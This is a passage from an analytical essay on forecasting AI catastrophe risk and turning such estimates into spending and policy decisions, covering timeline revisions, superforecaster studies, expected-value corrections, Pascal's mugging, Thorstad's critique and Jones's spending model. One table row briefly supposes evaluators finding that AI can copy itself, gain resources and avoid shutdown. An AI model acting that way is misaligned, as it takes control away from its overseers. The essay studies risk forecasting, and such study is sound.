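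The group has changed its forecasting model more than its story. The first version relied on METR's task lengths. In some runs it assumed that each doubling of task length would take 10% less time than the one before, on the theory that progress speeds up as AI learns general skills. In 2025 titotal showed how strongly this assumption affects the forecast. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months (5 / (1 − 0.9)). The task length becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or one hour, so the measurements of current AI hardly matter.

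The group came to share part of this concern. It said that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate in this way, and that nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation of coding. By mid-2026 it instead gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast at the time, that the gain doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

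| Current speed with AI | Doubling time of the gain | Time until a twentyfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times normal, the low end of a METR study | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 times normal, Kokotajlo's best guess | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 times normal, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 3.6 months | 10 months |

METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains. The range from 10 to 44 months thus comes mostly from disagreement about how much AI helps programmers now, which better measurement could reduce. A third method, which extrapolates the leading company's revenue, gave Kokotajlo about the same date as the other two, which made him more confident. But he had supplied the guesses for all three. The group acknowledged that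 its members might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed.

Both main authors moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They first moved them later partly because, when they wrote the scenario, they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. They then moved them earlier because of faster progress in 2026, including evidence that models were getting better at judging which research ideas to pursue. Other well-known forecasters made similar changes. In one collection of repeated forecasts, everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

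Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good, but forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next change. If they expect to be more worried in six months, they should be more worried today. A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that people react too slowly. These revisions went back and forth, which suggests that a best guess of 2028 or 2030 should come with a range of many years.

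Lifland has tried to allow for errors that the models don't capture. The group's 2025 model predicted superhuman coders in December 2028, but he chose 2030 because of unknown problems with the model. A year later, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. In mid-2026, a colleague similarly lowered the new model's 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 to 60%.

The group also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible. Previously, some members' assumptions about this had differed from what the documentation implied. The new condition makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to score. If a government slows AI development and full automation does not arrive by 2030, nobody will know whether the forecast was right.

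### From capabilities to catastrophe

All of this bears most directly on the early steps of a staged estimate. Carlsmith's first two steps are that powerful AI systems become feasible and that people have strong reasons to build them. If recent progress made both certain, his original total would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians for his steps would rise from 0.21% to 0.29%. The two estimates would be further apart than before, because most of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist.

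The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and it happened, which is a good reason to doubt their 0.38% for extinction. How much that estimate should change depends on how they arrived at it. One superforecaster might have multiplied a 20% chance of very powerful AI this century by a 1.9% chance that it kills everyone. Becoming certain of powerful AI would then raise the estimate fivefold, to 1.9%. Another might have multiplied 95% by 0.4%, and the same certainty would raise the estimate only to 0.4%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's steps were closer to the second position, and the benchmark results did not test the later steps that they doubted most.

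Faster AI progress changes near-term risk estimates much more than long-term ones. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. News of rapid progress then raises their probability that it arrives by 2036 from 20% to 60%, and by 2100 from 90% to 95%. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2036 triples, from 2% to 6%, while their estimate for 2100 rises only from 9% to 9.5%. An estimate for the next decade, like Hubinger's, therefore depends heavily on forecasts of capabilities, much more than an estimate for the whole century does.

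Faster progress could also change the later steps. If AI arrives ten years earlier than expected, researchers have less time to make it safe and governments have less time to prepare. Anyone who had counted on that time should raise the 10% as well. The size of the increase is again a guess, because benchmark forecasts don't cover how quickly safety research will advance or how officials will respond to a serious accident.

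The record contains a little evidence about how people respond. The AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both predicted considerably more public concern about AI than polls found. Both forecasts came mostly from people worried about AI. The error is a reason to doubt these forecasters' judgment about society's reactions, on which several of Carlsmith's later steps depend, but not a reason to lower their estimates of the risk, because a less alarmed public may also take fewer precautions.

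## From an estimate to a priority: expected value and its corrections

A funder who accepts an estimate of the risk from AI still has to decide what to pay for. The standard argument compares projects by their expected value per dollar:

expected value per dollar = value at stake × change in probability / cost

The value at stake can be enormous if it includes future people. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 10²⁴, an estimate that depends heavily on the possibility that humanity settles space. Their most cautious figure, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years. Even then, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a million lives.

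### Why the largest risk is not always the best target

NASA's Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit Earth, had cost $71 million by 2012. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of killing everyone if it hit, and that a warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. For pandemics, they use a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the next century and assume that spending $250 billion on health care would reduce that risk by 1%.

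| Spending | Extinction risk it addresses, per century | Reduction in risk per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| The first asteroid survey | about 1 in 140 million (implied by their figures) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Health care, against pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The pandemic risk was over 6,000 times the asteroid risk, yet a dollar spent on the asteroid survey did more than twice as much good as a dollar spent against pandemics. Now that astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids, the next dollar does more than 600 times as much good against pandemics as against asteroids.

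In an economic model of AI risk, the right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk money can remove. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in about the next decade. He assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of this risk and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Valuing each life at $10 million and ignoring future generations, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. But if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk, the best amount would be zero, even though the risk would still be 1%.

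Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varied inputs. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and about a third of the runs gave zero. He had no data on how well spending works, so he assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. The 8.1% therefore depends on a guess about effectiveness as much as on the guess about the risk.

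Better data will be hard to get. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to estimate cost-effectiveness, calls randomized trials impossible in this field. It rates direct estimates of risk reduction only a "maybe" and recommends estimating intermediate results instead.

### An estimate for one researcher

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) tried a direct estimate anyway. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between a career in AI safety research and starting companies to earn money to donate. Hazem compared AI safety work with donating to the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar.

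| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of that risk removed when total safety research doubles | 5% |
| The new researcher's contribution | 1.7 researcher-years, out of about 15,000 |
| Chance that nobody equally good would fill the job | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's top charities | $4,000 |

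Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying this by 5%, 0.75% and 30% gives a reduction in risk of about 1 in 54 million. With 90 billion people at stake, that is about 1,700 lives, which would cost $6.6 million to save through GiveWell's charities. Hazem's calculator gives $13.6 million, so it must include something missing from the listed inputs.

The 5% came from a commenter on an internet forum, and nobody has measured it. The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%, about 33 times as high. A member of the group noticed the error nearly six weeks after publication. Hazem thought it was probably introduced when using Claude to find sources, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

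The model also assumes that safety research helps. One commenter thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Yudkowsky commented that the hard part is making sure one's effect is positive. If a researcher has a 55% chance of reducing the risk and a 45% chance of increasing it by the same amount, the expected benefit is only a tenth of what it would be if the work were certain to reduce the risk by that amount.

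### Shrinking a rough estimate

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against acting on such numbers without adjusting them. He imagined someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but whose wild guess is that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If they took the guess literally, they would let the child drown.

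Karnofsky's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed without the estimate. The website BeerAdvocate does this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

For an estimate of a project's value, the equivalent is to weight the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances, assuming that both follow bell curves. Suppose the typical project scores 0 on a scale where each point is an order of magnitude, and true scores have a standard deviation of 1. A rough calculation gives a new project a score of 4, with an error of 2. The updated median is:

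(0/1² + 4/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 1/1.25 = 0.8

The project is probably about six times as good as a typical one (10^0.8), not 10,000 times as the calculation suggested. The updated mean is higher than this, but only about four times the mean for a project nobody has examined.

| Error of the estimate, in orders of magnitude | Updated score | Compared with a typical project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1,600 times as good |
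| 1 | 2 | 100 times |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6 times |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.5 times |

The error in the hypothetical grant calculation was about 1.2 orders of magnitude if the funder's ranges were right, and nearly 3 if the funder was as overconfident as people in the experiments. Karnofsky thought the discounts people usually apply, such as assuming a charity wastes 75% of its money, are far too small. If the error in the grant calculation is 2 orders of magnitude, the right correction is to divide the estimate by about 1,600.

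Choosing a prior raises the reference class problem again, and Karnofsky admits that nobody knows which charities to compare a deworming charity to. According to *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, he still rejects the reply that someone with a very weak prior can take rough estimates more or less literally. If projects' true values varied by three orders of magnitude instead of one, the project with a score of 4 would still be about 590 times as good as a typical one.

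The shape of the prior also matters. If project values follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, only about 1 project in 30,000 is at least 10,000 times as good as the typical one. A fat-tailed prior allows more exceptions. Suppose 1% of projects belong to an unusual group whose values have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If a project is estimated to be 10,000 times as good as the typical one, with a standard error of two orders of magnitude, the chance that it belongs to this group rises only to 1.6%, because it is much more likely to be an ordinary project that was overestimated. An estimate of 100 million times, with the same error, raises the chance to 24%. Given that estimate, a project in the unusual group would be about 350,000 times as good as the typical one, compared with about 40 times for an ordinary project.

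A fat tail therefore weakens the correction when error alone can't easily explain how high the estimate is. Someone who thinks AI safety has a few such exceptional projects can reasonably shrink their estimates less, but only when the errors are small compared with the claimed value.

### One model or several

Karnofsky doubted that people could usually make this correction with a formula. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes an informal alternative, cluster thinking. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess for each part and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weights each by how well its conclusion would probably survive further investigation.

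His example compares Charity A, which vaccinates children, with Charity B, which does research that might help humanity settle space. The sequence thinker cuts the estimate for B by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts prefer A, and by 95% because charities like A have a better record. Together these cuts divide B's estimate by 8,000, while the cuts for A divide its estimate by only four. B's estimate can still be higher if the value of settling space is large enough.

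A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one uncertain point in B's favour. Expert opinion, organizational quality and track record all favour A, so the cluster thinker chooses A. In cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another counts for no more than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as good.

Cluster thinking protects against a single bad number. Karnofsky mentions the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which has ten conditions with probabilities of 50% to 80% each. If the true probability of just one condition is 1 in 100,000, the result is useless. But if a cause is in fact 100,000 times as good as another, a cluster thinker will greatly underrate it. Experts and track records can also be wrong in the same way. A new danger has no track record, so cluster thinking will tend to dismiss the first people who warn of one.

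Cluster thinkers are also frustrating to argue with, because they can refuse to act on an argument even when they find no flaw in it. Karnofsky advises giving them better evidence for the argument's uncertain parts. He also thinks that sequence thinking is better for finding new ideas, and that the world has too little of it.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among many projects adds another error, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose ten projects are equally good, and the estimates of their value have errors of one order of magnitude. The project that looks best is the one whose value is most overestimated. On average, its estimate is too high by 1.54 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 35.

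James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. When three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average (*Optimizer's curse*, quoting their paper). With 30 options, it is too high by about two standard deviations (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*). If one standard deviation is an order of magnitude, the highest estimate is too high by a factor of about 7 with three options and about 100 with 30.

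The optimizer's curse remains when some options are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, admitted that they had understated it. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, a person picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 they originally reported.

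The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the person may still be choosing correctly. The mistake is expecting the choice to turn out as well as estimated. Companies bidding for a contract have a similar problem, because the lowest bidder has often underestimated the cost.

But the curse can also cause bad choices when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose a funder compares ten speculative projects of typical value with a well-tested project that is 100 times as good, and the estimates for the speculative projects have errors of two orders of magnitude. The speculative project with the highest estimate will seem about 1,200 times as good as it is, so it will usually look better than the tested one.

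Shrinking every estimate towards the prior before ranking the projects solves both problems, if the prior is right. The roughest estimates shrink the most, and the winner is no longer overestimated on average. The funder also has to know about any selection that happened before the estimates reached them. Someone who reads one impressive calculation for an AI safety project may not know how many less impressive ones its author discarded.

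### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small the probability that it is real, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

Karnofsky's answer applies the same correction, this time on an ordinary scale. Suppose the prior for the value of a person's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone claims a value of X with an error also equal to X, the updated value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so more extravagant threats deserve less attention.

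This works because Karnofsky assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error stayed at 1, the updated value would be X/2, and the stranger could always win by naming a larger number. A prior with fat enough tails would also bring the problem back. A reasonable person can therefore refuse to pay under Karnofsky's assumptions, but other reasonable assumptions don't lead to refusal.

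A simpler solution is to ignore all probabilities below some level, such as 1 in a million. This has costs of its own:

- A chance of 1 in 999,999 counts in full and one of 1 in 1,000,001 counts for nothing, although they are practically the same.
- The result depends on how people describe the risk. Someone could divide a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster into 2,000 different versions, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, and then ignore them all.
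- Small risks add up. If 10,000 workers each face a 1 in 2 million chance of death per day, more than one of them will die in a typical year of 250 working days.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities blocks Pascal's mugging without undermining longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly (*Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*).

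### How much of the future is at stake

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the usual figures for the value at stake are far too high. His first example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated in 2013 that Earth could hold 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years. Reducing existential risk by 1 in 100 million would then be worth 100 million lives.

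Thorstad replies that this holds only for a reduction in the total risk over the billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century would have to be about 2 in a million, whereas Ord puts the risk for this century at 1 in 6. People today may be able to reduce this century's risk, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

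The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. If the total risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that is 40 billion future lives, compared with 10¹⁴ in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate. A high total risk therefore weakens the case for reducing any one danger, unless the high risk is temporary.

Thorstad applied both points to a well-known estimate for pandemics, which assumed that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1%. The table shows the cost per year of life saved if the total risk from all dangers is 20% per century.

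| Extinction risk from pandemics, per century | Original estimate | After allowing for other dangers | If the spending also helps only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

GiveWell's best charities save a year of life for about $100, less than any figure in the last column. But many governments are willing to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so some of the corrected figures would still be good value for them.

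The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay as large as the planet can support. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, and the number is falling. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

Settling space would allow much larger populations, but the expected value of preventing extinction depends on how fast settlement happens. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) compared a project to prevent extinction with a global health project. If humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction has the higher expected value as long as the extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. That threshold falls to about 0.15% if, as Thorstad assumed, each colony grows for a thousand years before sending out settlers, and to roughly 1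 in a million if humanity never leaves Earth (*Paper summary: The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*).

Bentham's Bulldog's *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) replies that humanity might eventually make itself almost completely safe, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that such safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would survive long enough to reach it. Together, these probabilities reduce the value of preventing extinction now by a factor of 100, which hardly matters to him because he starts from an estimate of 10⁵² future lives.

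The reply works even with much smaller numbers. A 1% chance of 10¹⁴ future lives is worth 10¹² lives, 25 times Thorstad's 40 billion. Thorstad's largest reductions therefore require near certainty that the risk will stay high. But if there is also only a 1% chance that the population stays at ten billion, the expected number falls to 10¹⁰, not much more than the number of people alive today. To recover astronomical values, Bentham's Bulldog has to rely on small chances of vast populations in space, which makes his argument harder to distinguish from the mugger's.

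### Whether one project's effect is too small to count

People worried about AI often answer that their case is nothing like Pascal's mugging, because the risk is far above 1 in a million. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is far above that. But one donor or researcher can remove only a small part of the risk.

| What the probability refers to | Probability |
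|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | 1 in 260 |
| Doubling all safety research prevents a catastrophe (Hazem's inputs) | 1 in 2,700 |
| The invented grant prevents a catastrophe | 1 in 330,000 |
| One researcher prevents a catastrophe, if the risk is 25% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| One researcher prevents a catastrophe, if the risk is 0.75% | 1 in 54 million |

With a cutoff of 1 in a million, the reply holds for the whole field and for the invented grant, but fails for a single researcher. It is strongest for governments, which can act on a large scale. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead governments to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would.

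The researcher's effect is below the cutoff of 1 in a million, but that is a weak reason to give up the work. If everyone in the field quit for that reason, the field would lose its entire effect of 1 in 2,700. The case for one researcher's work also doesn't depend on a vast future population. In expected value, a 1 in 54 million chance of saving the eight billion people alive today is equivalent to saving about 150 lives, or to donating $590,000 to GiveWell's charities.

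Uncertainty about whether the work helps is a better reason for doubt. If the work has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, the $590,000 falls to $59,000. Hazem expected to work for 3.6 years before AGI arrives, so that is about $16,000 a year. Many professionals could donate that much instead. If the risk is 25%, as Samotsvety estimated, the same calculation gives about $540,000 a year, which very few people could match.

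## Decisions and policies when the estimates disagree

Governments and funders may have to act on AI risk without ever agreeing on its size. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the full results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, argued for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

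Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as extinction, or a collapse to fewer than a million people or a world economy under $1 trillion, lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Argument doesn't fully explain even the worried group's small drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring.

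Each group could summarize the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed over how fast things would go wrong. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar probabilities, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics.

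The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The table gives group medians for a few of these. Each pair gives the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
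| Respected AI safety researchers revise their view of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters revise their view of the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group would respond most to the people it already trusts. If safety researchers changed their minds, the worried group's estimate would change greatly, but the skeptics' would stay the same. Neither group expected news about AI's abilities, such as AI solving new mathematical problems, to change its estimate much.

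Low estimates are also slow to rise for a purely logical reason. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to see more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to a 0.1% risk.

One skeptic thought the disagreement might not matter much for policy. This person considered both a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills most of humanity far too high, and thought both called for the same response. Whether they do depends on what that response would require people to give up.

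### The case against using the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use such figures at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they list three ways a forecaster could persuade a doubter. Insurers can point to a record of similar cases. Astronomers can use a theory, since physics links the many small asteroids that have hit Earth to the rare large ones. Other forecasters can point to their own past success. They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI, because nothing similar has happened, no theory describes how people would lose control of a superintelligent system, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over. In their thought experiment about scoring, they overstate how hard it is to test such skill, but they are right that nobody has demonstrated it for events this rare.

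Their other argument is that in a liberal democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a law based on a forecast of extinction stops a company from releasing its AI model openly, the company loses business, and no official can explain to it why the forecast is 10% rather than 0.01%. This objection doesn't apply to private funders, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of extinction may help them. They also think forecasts of things like benchmark results and job losses have a role in public policy.

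One of the study's coauthors, who had since moved to the forecasting site Metaculus, defended stating probabilities on the grounds that people make claims about the future anyway, and a word like "negligible" is vaguer than a number. Numbers also make it easier to see how a forecast changes. Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance on December 15, 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, then 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while newspapers published confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on February 24.

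The Ukraine forecast is good evidence that probabilities can be useful for events with no obvious reference class. But the forecasters could follow troop movements week by week and had their answer within three months, advantages that a forecast for 2100 lacks.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

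According to the essay, people who cite high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom bear a greater burden of proof, so they have to defend those estimates against every likely upward bias. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk but treat this as outside their subject.

This rule is sound for deciding who must argue their case first in a debate over a new law, but poor for estimating the risk, because an official who corrects only for upward errors will end up with a figure that is too low. The prediction that restrictions would backfire is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so it needs the same defence as the forecasts it is meant to rebut.

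Regulators are arguably not alone in imposing something on others, since a company that builds a dangerous system exposes people who never agreed to the danger. Governments commonly require drug makers to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, without anyone first having to prove it harmful. A legislator could treat AI developers the same way, though this would be much easier to justify with specific evidence of danger than with a survey median.

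The burden of justification should also grow with how much a policy takes from people and how coercive it is. A ban needs better reasons than tax-funded research does, because a ban takes a great deal from some people and may be hard to reverse, while research funding takes a little from everyone and is easy to stop.

### How small an effect would be worth the money

A break-even test avoids the question of how large the risk is and asks how much a policy would have to reduce it:

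required cut in risk = cost / (lives at stake × value of each life)

For a $1 billion programme and eight billion lives valued at $1 million each, the answer is 1 in 8 million. The table compares this with two more expensive policies.

| Cost of the policy | Required cut in risk | Share of the risk it must remove if the risk is 0.1% | Share if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
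| $100 billion | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 8,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 800 | more than all of it | 1 in 80 |

People whose risk estimates differ a hundredfold could easily agree to spend $1 billion, but they could not agree on the $10 trillion policy, which might be a restriction that costs the world $1 trillion a year for ten years. At a risk of 0.1%, even a restriction that removed the whole danger would not be worth that much. The skeptic who wanted the same response at 1% and 25% was therefore right about cheap policies and some expensive ones. But the claim is wrong for expensive policies if the risk is 0.12%, the median skeptic's estimate for existential catastrophe.

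The test counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should reason this way, because arguments from the far future would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which democratic governments can't demand. The result also depends on whose lives a government counts. If a country of ten million people values only its own citizens, at $1 million each, spending $1 billion alone is justified only if it cuts the risk by at least 1 in 10,000. That is 800 times the cut that would justify the spending for the world as a whole, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

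The test requires an estimate of how well the programme works, and these estimates differ even more than estimates of the risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's US GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. At that rate, $1 billion removes about 1/80,000 of the risk. Hazem, estimating the effect of a single researcher, assumed that doubling all safety research would remove 5% of the risk. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, $1 billion would remove about 1/70 of the risk.

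| Assumed effect of $1 billion | Benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Benefit if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 1 in 80,000 of the risk | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Removes 1 in 70 of the risk | $110 billion | $11,000 billion |

The two assumptions differ by a factor of more than 1,000, while the medians in the 22-person study differed by a factor of about 170. Neither assumption is based on any measurement, and the programme could also make things worse.

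A programme can pass the test without being the best use of the money. A donor could give $1 billion to GiveWell's top charities and save about 250,000 lives at $4,000 each. To match that, the programme has to cut the risk by 1 in 32,000. Even under the more hopeful assumption, it falls short if the risk is 0.1%. If the risk is 10%, it does about 45 times as much good as the charities, before the donor discounts the estimate for its roughness. The size of the risk can therefore matter to a donor with good alternatives even when the sum is modest.

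### Jones's spending model

In Jones's model, people choose what share of GDP to spend on AI safety each year until the danger arrives. They should raise that share until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He grants that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

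The best-known result from Jones's model is spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, at a 1% risk. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls the broader conclusion that society should be investing significantly "incontrovertible", but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending.

A break-even test casts doubt on the 15.8%. GDP per person is about $85,000. Under Jones's assumptions, spending all of it for a year lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that 0.25-point cut is worth $25,000 to each person, less than a third of its cost.

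This appears to happen because the units don't match. The model measures the value of a life in years of income, but its spending share applies to ten years of income. Using the same units for both is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten.

| Risk with no safety spending | Best yearly spending, as Jones solves the model | Best yearly spending, with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing | nothing |
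| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | nothing |
| 10% | about 40% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP |

With matching units, the best amount to spend is zero for any risk below about 2.4%. This is little reassurance, because it depends on Jones's effectiveness curve. He assumes that the first billion dollars removes hardly more of the risk than the hundredth billion. In real research, the first people can usually choose the most promising problems, so early money probably does much more good than he assumes. He also says that spending about $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. That isn't true on his own curve at a 1% risk, but it would be if early spending were several times as effective as he assumes.

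A person who finds 0.1% and 10% equally likely doesn't need to choose between them. The average risk is about 5%, and with matching units the model's recommended spending is then a little over 8% of GDP. The lower estimate affects this result almost entirely by halving the weight on the higher one.

Published forecasts don't quite fit Jones's model. The model uses the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, while most forecasters give the risk after whatever precautions they expect. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology doubted that the risk without safety spending has a clear meaning for AI, because making a system do what its owner wants is part of making a product that sells.

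### Plans that hold up across the range

Deep uncertainty means people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities to use in it. Robust decision making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for such cases, starts from plans instead of a forecast. The analyst lists several plans, works out how each would do in a wide range of possible futures, and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The analyst then changes the plans to remove the worst failures and tests them all again.

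In an invented example, a research programme costs $100 billion and removes 5% of the risk, while a restriction on AI development costs $10 trillion and halves the risk. The restriction might instead backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and raise the risk by half. At $1 million per life, a catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion. The table gives each plan's cost plus the expected loss from the remaining risk.

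| Plan | Total if the risk is 0.1% | Total if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $8 trillion | $800 trillion |
| Research programme | $7.7 trillion | $760 trillion |
| Restriction that works | $14 trillion | $410 trillion |
| Restriction that backfires | $22 trillion | $1,210 trillion |

The research programme is better than doing nothing at both levels of risk, so people can start it without first agreeing on the risk. The restriction is better than the programme only if the restriction works and the risk is above about 0.28%.

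One common way to choose between the programme and the restriction is to pick the one with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a plan turns out in a given future than the best plan for that future. If the restriction is sure to work, its largest regret is about $6 trillion, at the low risk, while the programme's is $350 trillion, at the high risk, so the restriction is clearly the better choice by this method. If the analyst also includes futures in which the restriction backfires, its largest regret rises to $450 trillion and the programme becomes the better choice. The method requires no probabilities, but somebody has to decide which futures to include, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too.

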